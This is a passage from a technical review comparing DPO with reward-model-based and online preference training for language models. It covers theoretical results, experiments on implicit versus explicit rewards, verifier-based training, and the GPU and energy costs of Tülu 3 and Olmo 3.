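| Policy can represent the best policy | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if both models represent the same functions |

For each result that one method is at least as good as the other, they construct a case in which that method is strictly better. The cases again use three responses. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ have a reward of 12, $y_3$ has a reward of 0, $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, $x$, which lies between −4 and 4, and it gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1. It can therefore make either $y_1$ or $y_2$ more likely than $y_3$, but not both.

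Two-stage training learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in this limited class. That policy has $x = 4$ (or, by symmetry, −4), gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 86.7%, 1.6% and 11.7%, and has a value of about 9.9. DPO instead fits all the preferences at once. Pairs in which $y_1$ beats $y_3$ push $x$ up, and pairs in which $y_2$ beats $y_3$ push it down equally hard. DPO therefore ends at $x = 0$, where the bad response, $y_3$, gets a third of the probability and the policy's value is 8.

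Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which trains on fresh responses, also ends at $x = 0$ in this case, even with a sampling scheme called PILAF. PILAF draws some pairs of responses from the current policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model, and the other comes from a version pulled back toward it. When the policy can represent the optimum and the implicit reward is already nearly right, PILAF makes the online DPO loss approximate the reinforcement learning objective.

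Now suppose the reward model has this limitation and the policy has none. By the same symmetry, the reward model gives all three responses equal scores, so two-stage training leaves the reference model unchanged, with a value of 8. DPO can fit the preferences directly. It splits nearly all the probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$, for a value of about 11.6.

### When online DPO beats both

The last case limits both models in the same way and sets the rewards to 24, 12 and 0. Two-stage training and offline DPO then find the same policy, as the equivalence theorem would suggest. Because the models always place $y_3$ halfway between $y_1$ and $y_2$, raising $y_1$ means incorrectly ranking $y_2$ below $y_3$. Offline training reaches a compromise at $x \approx 1.5$, which gives the best response a probability of only 59%.

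Online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy, goes to $x = 4$ and gives the best response a probability of 87%. As the policy comes to favour $y_1$, it rarely generates a pair of $y_2$ and $y_3$, so errors on that pair have less and less influence. The policy's value rises from about 15.6 to 20.3. Fresh responses can thus help without any change in the loss, because they let a limited model use its capacity on the comparisons that matter for its current behaviour.

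However, the theorem assumes that online DPO receives true preferences for its new responses, while two-stage training has them only for the reference model's responses. Most online DPO experiments with language models used a fixed reward model or another language model to label responses. The theorem is closest to runs that use a verifier or in which the developer keeps collecting human judgments.

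When the reward model and the policy are limited in different ways, neither method is consistently better. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a more flexible reward model fits the preferences better, but optimizing the restricted policy against it gives a worse result than DPO.

They expect the policy to be the more limited model in practice. At each token, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\beta}\Big)$$

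where $q^*$ depends on the rewards of all the ways the reference model might continue the response. A reward model only has to judge the finished text. If this argument is right, two-stage training should usually have the advantage, especially with a small policy.

### Learning a sparse reward from fewer pairs

With limited data, the two methods can perform differently even when both models can represent the truth. Shi and colleagues analyse a task in which each response has two tokens. Each token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. Such a reward is called sparse.

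A reward model only has to find those $k$ features. DPO's policy also has to choose the first token according to how good the second is likely to be, which depends on the reference model. This adds a term to the policy's target that can involve all $d$ features, so the target is no longer sparse.

They measure the average squared error in the predicted reward difference between the two responses in each of $n$ training pairs. Leaving out constants, the errors are

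$$\text{reward model: at most } \frac{k \log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69. The reward model would then need roughly a fourteenth as many pairs as DPO to reach the same error. A companion theorem shows that the gap also applies to the value of the trained policies.

The theorem's lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, or a million pairs in this example. The reward model's bound assumes a training method that directly limits the number of features, which is generally impractical to compute. For a practical alternative, an $\ell_1$ penalty that favours small weights, the paper proves a weaker bound of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. With a million pairs, this bound is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO, so the proof does not establish an advantage for the practical method. The proof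 also covers only two tokens and treats part of the answer as known.

Real rewards may still be sparse enough for the underlying idea to matter. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a reward model with a frozen backbone worked well using only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features.

### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2-Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using safety data and three random seeds. They used an existing harmlessness reward model as the ground truth. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

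Two-stage training beat online DPO when the policy was weakened and the true reward was used. Online DPO won when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was also weakened. When neither was weakened, two-stage training gained a clear advantage as the rewards were scaled up. This fits the paper's analysis of PILAF, whose approximation gets worse with larger rewards.

The test with a weakened reward model was uneven, because online DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward while two-stage training used the weakened model's scores. For stability, two-stage training also replaced PPO with a regression loss that fits differences in implicit reward to differences in the reward model's scores, so the results may not carry over to PPO.

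A separate test compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward, using 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The reward model outperformed the implicit reward as the number of pairs fell, for both safety and overall quality. This supports the prediction about limited data more directly than the theorem does, because the reward model used no special method for sparse rewards, but it does not show that reward sparsity caused the difference.

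Shi and colleagues also cite earlier studies as support, including the sentiment test in the original DPO paper. They attribute DPO's lead in that test to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat PPO there when PPO had the true reward, so poor optimization by PPO is a better explanation.

### What a controlled experiment should find

Each theory predicts that a different change to an experiment should widen or close the gap.

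| Theory | Change to the experiment | Predicted result | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence, Swamy and colleagues | Match pairs, starting model and optimizer, with models that represent the same functions | No gap | A gap remained in their own test |
| Unseen responses, Xu and colleagues | Start further from the preference data | DPO loses more than PPO | Found on safety and code |
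| Coverage, Song and colleagues | Add a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO | DPO improves and drifts less | Found, but PPO stayed ahead |
| Limited policy, Shi and colleagues | Use a smaller policy with the same reward model | Two-stage training gains on DPO | Found on GPT-2 |
| Limited reward model, Shi and colleagues | Use a weaker reward model | DPO gains on two-stage training | Found on GPT-2, with unequal labels |
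| Sparse reward, Shi and colleagues | Use fewer preference pairs | The reward model's lead over DPO's implicit reward grows | Found on GPT-2 |

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, online policies did better than offline policies at the same KL divergence, which suggests that weak control of the divergence is not the whole problem. The gap shrank slowly as the policy grew relative to the proxy, which fits the theory of a limited policy. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, PPO with low-scoring reward models did worse than DPO, as theory predicts for weak reward models.

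The close match between online DPO and GRPO on mathematics is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues would predict this for a policy that can represent the best solution, because the verifier supplies the true reward. But the two losses produce nearly the same updates in that setting, so the methods would probably match even if the policy could not represent the best solution. It would be more informative to train policies of several sizes with the same verifier and compare offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO at equal KL divergence. If GRPO leads because the policy is too limited, its lead over both kinds of DPO should shrink as the policy grows. If offline DPO trails because of poor data coverage, it should catch up when its data become broader, even with a small policy.

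## Why training a reward model first can help without adding data

Swamy and colleagues proved that direct and two-stage training reach the same policy under ideal conditions, then found a gap in an experiment designed to come close to those conditions. Their online runs labelled new responses with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that offline DPO used. Let $r^*$ be people's true preferences, $D$ the pairs, $\hat r$ the reward model and $\pi$ the policy trained against it. For a given starting model, the data-processing inequality from information theory gives

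$$I(r^*;\pi) \;\le\; I(r^*;\hat r) \;\le\; I(r^*;D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reward model can only lose information about what people prefer, and labelling new responses with it restores none. But the inequality limits what a perfect learner could extract from the pairs, and DPO is not a perfect learner. Training a reward model first can help if it makes better use of the same pairs.

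### Online DPO won with the same pairs and the same loss

The main experiment used TL;DR and Pythia models. After SFT, Swamy and colleagues trained offline DPO directly on about 92,900 preference pairs. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model of the same size from the same SFT checkpoint on those pairs. They then sampled 25 summaries of every post from the policy and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for the DPO loss. They sampled all the summaries before training began, so this "online DPO" amounts to one round of iterative DPO.

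GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries of 600 posts. The win rates are averages over three seeds.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Starting from the SFT model and with the same number of gradient steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both sizes. The choice of posts alone gives a single run's win rate a standard error of about two points, so seeing the lead at both sizes and over three seeds makes it more credible.

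At 1.4B, online training with a reward model raised the offline DPO model's win rate by almost ten points, even though both models had trained on the same preference pairs. A second epoch of offline DPO raised it by only 2.5 points. At 2.8B, online training also improved the offline DPO model, but starting from the SFT model worked slightly better.

Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning the offline baseline, and it scored well above the offline DPO results in earlier work. To check that the online policy was not just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments, they computed a training objective that combines the likelihood of the preference data with a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples. Online DPO improved the offline policy on that measure too.

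Besides the responses, the runs differed in compute and in how they calculated the DPO loss. Online DPO used far more compute because it generated 25 summaries per post, over two million in total. The policy sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so the online runs multiplied the logits (the scores behind the token probabilities) by ten when computing the loss. This makes the margin more sensitive to changes in the weights, so the same learning rate and $\beta$ may not have produced equally strong updates.

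### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues argue, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that fresh samples are not valuable in themselves. The reward model supplies all the labels, and with unlimited computation one could work out the best policy under that model without sampling. Computation is limited in practice, however, so sampling could still be useful.

Weak regularization cannot be the whole explanation, because offline DPO and online DPO from the SFT model used the same reference model and $\beta$.

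Redundant samples might also make optimization easier. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a Sudoku, where the given numbers already determine the solution but a few more make it quicker to find. To test this, they added prompts from the SFT dataset to the online run, nearly tripling its training set, but the win rate hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since the original prompts may already have provided all the benefit of redundant samples.

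Reward models may also make better use of broad data, but online DPO does not need such data to improve an offline DPO policy. The human-labelled pairs compare summaries from many different models. When the researchers replaced them with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.

In the same test, online DPO from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this, because both runs trained on the SFT model's summaries and the reward model could only imitate GPT-4o's labels. The result suggests that much of the six-point lead in the main experiment came from training on the policy's own summaries instead of other models'.

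### Scoring whole responses or adding up tokens

The remaining explanation is that reward models generalize better than policies do. An ordinary, or explicit, reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the finished response, a vector $h(x,y)$. DPO's implicit reward instead adds up a term for every token:

$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y), \qquad r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

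where $u$ is a learned vector of weights.

Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward with a third version, which adds up token log-probabilities but has no reference model. On held-out preference pairs, the explicit reward model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward the least. They then used each to pick the best of up to 25 summaries generated by the SFT model or the offline DPO model. As the number of summaries grew, the win rates came to follow the same order. Picking among the DPO policy's summaries with DPO's own implicit reward could improve on the policy, but picking with the explicit reward model improved on it more.

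Part of the difference may come from tuning, because the explicit reward models were trained at ten times the learning rate of the other two. The researchers chose the lower rate because it improved DPO's performance, but the rate that produces the best summaries may not produce the best classifier.

Earlier work had found a gap only on unfamiliar data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma and Mistral models with two to seven billion parameters. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset and over 90% on pairs from other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by as much as 7%.

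Lin and colleagues also tested whether this affects the trained policy. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. Either an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback or the DPO policy's implicit reward labelled the responses to those prompts. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Labeller | After offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
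|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

This comparison separates the effect of new responses from that of the reward model better than the Pythia experiment. Both runs trained on new responses, with labels derived from the same original pairs. New responses with implicit labels added one point to the win rate, while explicit labels added 3.8. The differences are small for a benchmark of 805 prompts, so they need confirmation on larger models.

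### Learning to judge before learning to write

Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap arises because judging a response is easier than writing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, and a few examples may be enough. A policy has to learn which way to turn at every cell, so it needs data covering all of them.

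Their hypothesis is that summarization has the same structure. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model ends up in a set $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$ of relatively simple rewards. Reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are best for one of those rewards:

$$\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}) = \Big\{ \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_r\big] \;:\; r \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}} \Big\}, \qquad \pi^*_r(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$$

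Offline DPO searches the whole policy class $\Pi$, while two-stage training in effect searches only the subset of policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the language model can represent the best policy for each simple reward, two-stage training gives the same result as fitting the preference pairs directly within this subset. A narrower search needs fewer pairs. It is hard to see how DPO could impose the same restriction, because listing the policies in the subset requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for each reward.

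DPO still faces this difficulty. Its algebra uses only a logarithm to compute a policy's implicit reward, but finding the best policy for a given reward takes reinforcement learning. DPO removes the reward model but still has to learn the best policy's token probabilities from the pairs, and Shi and colleagues also identified these as the harder target.

This account depends on the assumption that neural networks tend to favour simple functions. When the reward model and the policy are the same size, training searches through equally many functions for each, so a standard counting argument gives neither an advantage. The tendency to favour simple functions is well documented, but researchers disagree about its cause.

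Swamy and colleagues tested the size of the reward model in best-of-N sampling as evidence that judging summaries is simple. Reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters chose about equally good summaries, whether the policy had 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters, although the larger policy wrote better summaries. Reward model size may matter more for tasks other than writing short summaries. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved best-of-16 results by nearly twice as much as a 13-billion-parameter one.

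### Tests that remove the difference in difficulty

If online DPO does better because judging responses is easier than writing them, its advantage should disappear when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tried to make them equally hard in two ways.

The researchers simplified the writing task by asking for two-word summaries, so the policy had almost no later tokens to plan for. GPT-4o wrote the preference pairs, labelled them and judged the results.

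They also made the judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. The models never saw the references for the test posts. A perfect judge would have to know the reference for every post and could copy it out as the summary, so writing would be no harder than judging.

The table shows the results for Pythia-1.4B, with ordinary summaries for comparison.

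| Task | Offline DPO | Online DPO from that model | Offline DPO, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% | 52.2% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% | – |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

As predicted, online DPO's advantage disappeared or nearly disappeared in both tests. On ROUGE-L, a second epoch of offline DPO still helped slightly, so the online run still had room to improve.

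However, other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so stored pairs cover more of them and the policy can drift less. In the ROUGE-L test, the SFT model wrote all the stored summaries, which removes much of the mismatch that fresh responses would correct. The reward model also had no access to the references for new posts, so its labels may have been poor. Shi and colleagues instead take the ROUGE-L result as a sign that online DPO cannot help much when the policy is too limited to represent the best solution.

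The account also predicts that the gap will close with unlimited preference data, because enough pairs would eventually determine the right policy directly. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They argue that summarization probably needs far more pairs than the dataset contains. That is possible, but this result does little to test the theory, which allows for either a constant or a shrinking gap. It is also unclear why this gap is wider than the six points in the main comparison, which started online DPO from the same SFT model.

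### A language model can judge what it cannot write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. If the implicit reward is less accurate because its model must also learn to write good responses, it should do badly on problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start.

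In one experiment, an implicit and an explicit reward model were each trained from Pythia-1B to tell real cycles in a graph from false ones. On new graphs, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. Yet the language model that defines the implicit reward never generated a correct cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on.

A theorem shows why this is possible. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if

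$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the factor is about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could rank answers perfectly and still need nearly seven billion attempts to write one.

The implicit reward's lower accuracy elsewhere must therefore have another cause. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may still explain why policies trained with DPO and with reinforcement learning perform differently. Their result even supports the idea that ranking and writing are separate skills. So does Tang and colleagues' finding that online policies wrote better responses than offline ones but were worse at classifying pairs.

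### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a reliance on particular tokens. They analyse a simplified case in which training changes only the network's last layer. One update on a preference pair changes the explicit score of an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$h(\bar x,\bar y) \cdot \big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big)$$

The reward model's score for an unseen response rises if that response's representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. These representations capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually scores higher after the update. The change in the implicit reward also depends on whether the responses share tokens. At each position, raising the probability of one word leaves less for the others, so making the chosen wording more likely can make a paraphrase less likely.

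In a controlled test, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four fixed wordings of each. Both kinds of model learned this perfectly. On new wordings, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had reversed their ranking of the new wordings.

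They then trained both kinds on ordinary datasets, using six models with one to eight billion parameters and three seeds. The table shows average accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
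| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Lin and colleagues draw. The explicit reward model performed much better on new wording, but the implicit reward did better when models trained on general chat were used to judge mathematics and code. Shi and colleagues overlook this exception when they cite the same results as evidence that DPO is worse at learning rewards.

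During online training, the wording of the policy's answers usually changes gradually while the prompts stay similar, so an explicit reward model should usually be the better labeller. The advantage is less certain when developers add prompts from a new field, such as mathematics prompts for a reward model trained on chat.

Razin and colleagues also found that explicit reward models separate responses by wider margins, which can speed up policy-gradient training. The wider margins cannot explain the Pythia results, because the DPO loss used only the reward model's ranking, not the size of its scores.

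### How this fits with on-policy sampling

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is the main reason online training works better. A reward model alone cannot explain their shuffled-replay result, because shuffling changed only the order of the pairs, not their labels.

The evidence best fits a combined explanation, in which the reward model extends the original preferences to new responses and on-policy sampling supplies the responses on which the reward model's labels are most useful. Sampling alone does not fully explain the gains, because both policies in Lin and colleagues' experiment trained on fresh responses, and the one with explicit labels gained almost four times as much. In the Pythia experiment with pairs written by the SFT model, however, adding a reward model brought no gain until the policy had changed and written new summaries.

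It is less certain why the explicit reward model extends those preferences so well. Judging a response is simpler than writing one, and implicit rewards are sensitive to wording. Both could contribute. Training DPO on several paraphrases of every response could help separate the two causes. This should close much of the gap if wording is the main problem, but it would not make writing any easier.

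### Tasks with a verifier

With a verifier, new information does enter during training, because each check shows whether a particular response is correct, which the original data may not reveal. The data-processing inequality therefore no longer limits what the policy can learn to what a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues likewise note that online training has a clear advantage when the true reward is available, but that the advantage is much less obvious with a learned reward.

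How much a check adds depends on how predictable the result is. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, one check provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about whether the response is correct. This is one bit when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.01, and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails.

DPO can use these new labels as well as GRPO can, as long as someone keeps collecting them. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, DPO with refreshed responses performed about as well as GRPO, while offline DPO did worse. A verifier already scores the responses there, so the results can be explained without appealing to the benefit of learning a simple reward model first.

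*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues) proves that using a verifier to guide reinforcement learning or search is far better than imitating successful reasoning traces. The proof covers only imitation, so it does not establish the same advantage over DPO on pairs labelled by a verifier.

For tasks without a verifier, Swamy and colleagues recommend using scarce human labels to train a judge when judging seems easier than writing. They also expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as long conversations and agent tasks, though their own experiments went no further than summaries of 53 tokens.

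## Training cost and the methods model developers chose

Preference training often works better with newly generated responses and a separate reward model, but both require extra compute. In published runs, online reinforcement learning has used 2 to 145 times as many GPU hours as DPO, mostly because the policy has to generate text throughout training. Several developers of open models use DPO first for general preferences, then online reinforcement learning on tasks that a verifier can check.

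### Models held in memory

In common mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer, training a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weights and gradients take 2 bytes each, and a full-precision copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages together take 12. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for its weights. An eight-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen.

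The table applies these figures to setups in which every model has eight billion parameters. It leaves out the intermediate results of each computation, which can add a lot when responses are long.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| Ordinary DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | Copy of the policy for generation | 144 GB |
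| Online DPO, or GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model, copy for generation | 176 GB |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value function | Reference model, reward model, copy for generation | 304 GB |

The saving in the first row is possible because offline DPO's responses never change. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues ran the reference model over the dataset once, stored its log-probabilities and removed it from memory. They also processed the chosen and rejected responses separately. The two changes lowered peak memory and left the training loss almost the same.

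The value function accounts for most of PPO's extra memory. It can also create a need for a reward model even when a verifier already supplies the rewards. Lambert and colleagues got their best results by starting the value function from a trained reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that switching to GRPO removed this need for its 32-billion-parameter model. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO has a further advantage over GRPO in the training step because it processes two responses per prompt instead of a whole group.

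### Generation takes most of the time

A language model can process all the tokens of a stored response in parallel, but it has to generate a new response one token at a time. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

The researchers tried to speed up PPO by generating responses to 512 prompts at once instead of 64, while keeping the number of updates the same. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the overall score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Generating four responses to each of 256 prompts took 32 hours and scored 61.4. DPO had scored 61.0 on the same dataset after about nine hours, so the 12-hour PPO run lost most of PPO's lead. These differences are close to the noise between runs, but their direction fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that PPO does worse when it trains on older responses. With 512 prompts at once, the last responses are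 seven updates old when PPO uses them.

Reasoning models need much more compute to generate responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that reasons at length first. During reinforcement learning, the Think models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32B model, 20 machines generated responses and 8 trained the policy, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose responses were at most 2,048 tokens long, used more GPUs for training (32) than for generation (8).

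Software also greatly affects the cost. If a batch of responses has to finish before the next batch can start, one very long response leaves many processors idle. Ettinger and colleagues instead started a new response whenever one finished, which avoided wasting up to 54% of the generation compute. With this and other improvements, they repeated a 15-day training run of a 7B model in 6 days, with similar results. A published cost for online training can therefore become outdated even if the algorithm stays the same.

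Offline DPO needs generated text too, but a developer can generate it once and reuse it in every tuning run. Generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million GPU hours, on slower chips than those used for training, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). That total covers SFT, DPO and the filtering of reinforcement learning prompts, so DPO's share is unknown. Compute figures for DPO training alone exclude data generation.

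### Measured GPU hours

The table compares the final DPO and online training runs of several models. The Tülu 3 figures are the reported hours multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | DPO | Online reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Li | 0.07 | 6.1 | About 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Li | 0.33 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 520 | 7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 1,216 | 2,880 | 2 |
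| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,777 | 17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 775 | 5,706 | 7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 286 | 9,760 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 661 | 95,900 | 145 |

Only Li used DPO and online training as alternatives for the same task. Li describes the online run at 0.5B as 46 times as expensive, but that figure compares elapsed time and does not count the second GPU. In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the two methods were successive stages with different data, so the ratios show how the developers divided their compute, not how much compute would be needed to replace one method with the other. The Tülu 3 figures also exclude the 72 GPU hours used to train the 8B reward model.

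Much of the variation comes from how much text the policy generates. Olmo 3 32B Think trained on about 18.7 billion tokens in its online stage, 33 times as many as the Instruct version. The methods differ even more in energy use than in GPU hours. Morrison and colleagues found that GPUs drew about 600 watts while generating responses and between 272 and 361 watts during DPO. For the 32B Think model, online training used nearly 200 times as much energy as DPO.

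Online training can also be a small part of total training compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU hours for the reinforcement learning run behind its released model, compared with about 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning run lasted only 40 steps, and the list excludes tests and discarded runs.

### Tuning runs narrow the gap

Morrison and colleagues also counted the experiments and failed runs behind Olmo 3:

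| Stage | Final runs, GPU hours | Development, GPU hours | Development hours per final hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 34 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 11 |

Across the final runs, online training took 59 times as much compute as DPO. With development included, it took 21 times as much. The developers apparently tried more settings with DPO because each run took little compute, so they saved less compute than you would expect from the final runs alone.

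Those extra experiments can improve the model. While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used DPO to compare preference mixes, and the 14 mixes they list scored between 60.5 and 62.3. Ettinger and colleagues could not explore their online stage as thoroughly because each experiment was long and expensive. They tested algorithm changes mainly on mathematics and reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model. If data matters more than the algorithm, as earlier comparisons suggest, being able to test many datasets is a substantial advantage of DPO.

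### How equal compute could change a ranking

The main comparisons of DPO and online training did not give both methods the same total compute. A simple calculation shows what might happen if DPO used its spare compute for tuning. Suppose that DPO's scores across reasonable settings follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that a developer can reliably identify the best of $n$ runs. The expected score of that run is

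$$\mu + e_n\,\tau, \qquad e_8 \approx 1.42, \quad e_9 \approx 1.49$$

If online training leads DPO's average by $\Delta$ points, DPO catches up when $\tau$ is at least $\Delta/e_n$.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that training PPO and its reward model on UltraFeedback took about 82 hours, enough time for nine DPO runs if the machines were the same size. PPO led by an average of 0.7 points across datasets. The best of nine DPO runs with different settings would close that gap if their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. In Li's experiment, GRPO used as much compute as eight DPO runs and led by 8.9 points, so the standard deviation would have to be about 6.3 points for the best of eight DPO runs to match it.

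The six length-normalized DPO runs for Tülu 3 had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, or 1.4 without the worst run. Variation of that size could erase PPO's lead but probably not GRPO's. Even the best of Li's 20 DPO-style losses scored about four points below GRPO. This calculation somewhat favors DPO over PPO, because the researchers had already tuned DPO in pilot runs and PPO might also improve with more tuning. Still, it suggests that a lead of less than one point is weak evidence about which method a developer with a fixed budget should choose.

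### DPO as a stage before online training

The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 with DPO, which it chose partly for its lower cost, and then ran PPO with verifiers on about 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts. It kept this order for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. DPO still needed tuning for each new base model. For OLMo 2, the institute tried five learning rates, and the best was four times the one used for Tülu 3 8B.

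Olmo 3's DPO stage relies on delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either one. For the Think models, Qwen3-32B generated every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B generated every rejected one. This also removed the need for the varied pool of models whose responses a language model judged in the developers' earlier pipeline. Such a pool was hard to assemble because there were few open models with full reasoning available at the time.

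*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that preference pairs can work even when both responses come from weak models. DPO on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model paired with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised the Tülu 3 8B SFT model's average score from 57.2 to 63.4, although the policy had written none of the responses. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a clear gap in quality was not enough when both responses came from later stages of an online run. The results may differ because an SFT model is more likely to write responses like a small model's than like a heavily trained policy's. Neither result shows whether online training on the same prompts would have produced larger gains.

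Open-model developers were still choosing different methods in 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Because the DPO model was already strong at mathematics, the developers limited reinforcement learning to instruction following. They then trained a final model to combine the skills of the DPO model and the reinforcement learning model. Mellum 2's developers went straight from SFT to a variant of GRPO. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so they avoided using a reward model, whose errors might have dominated the updates.

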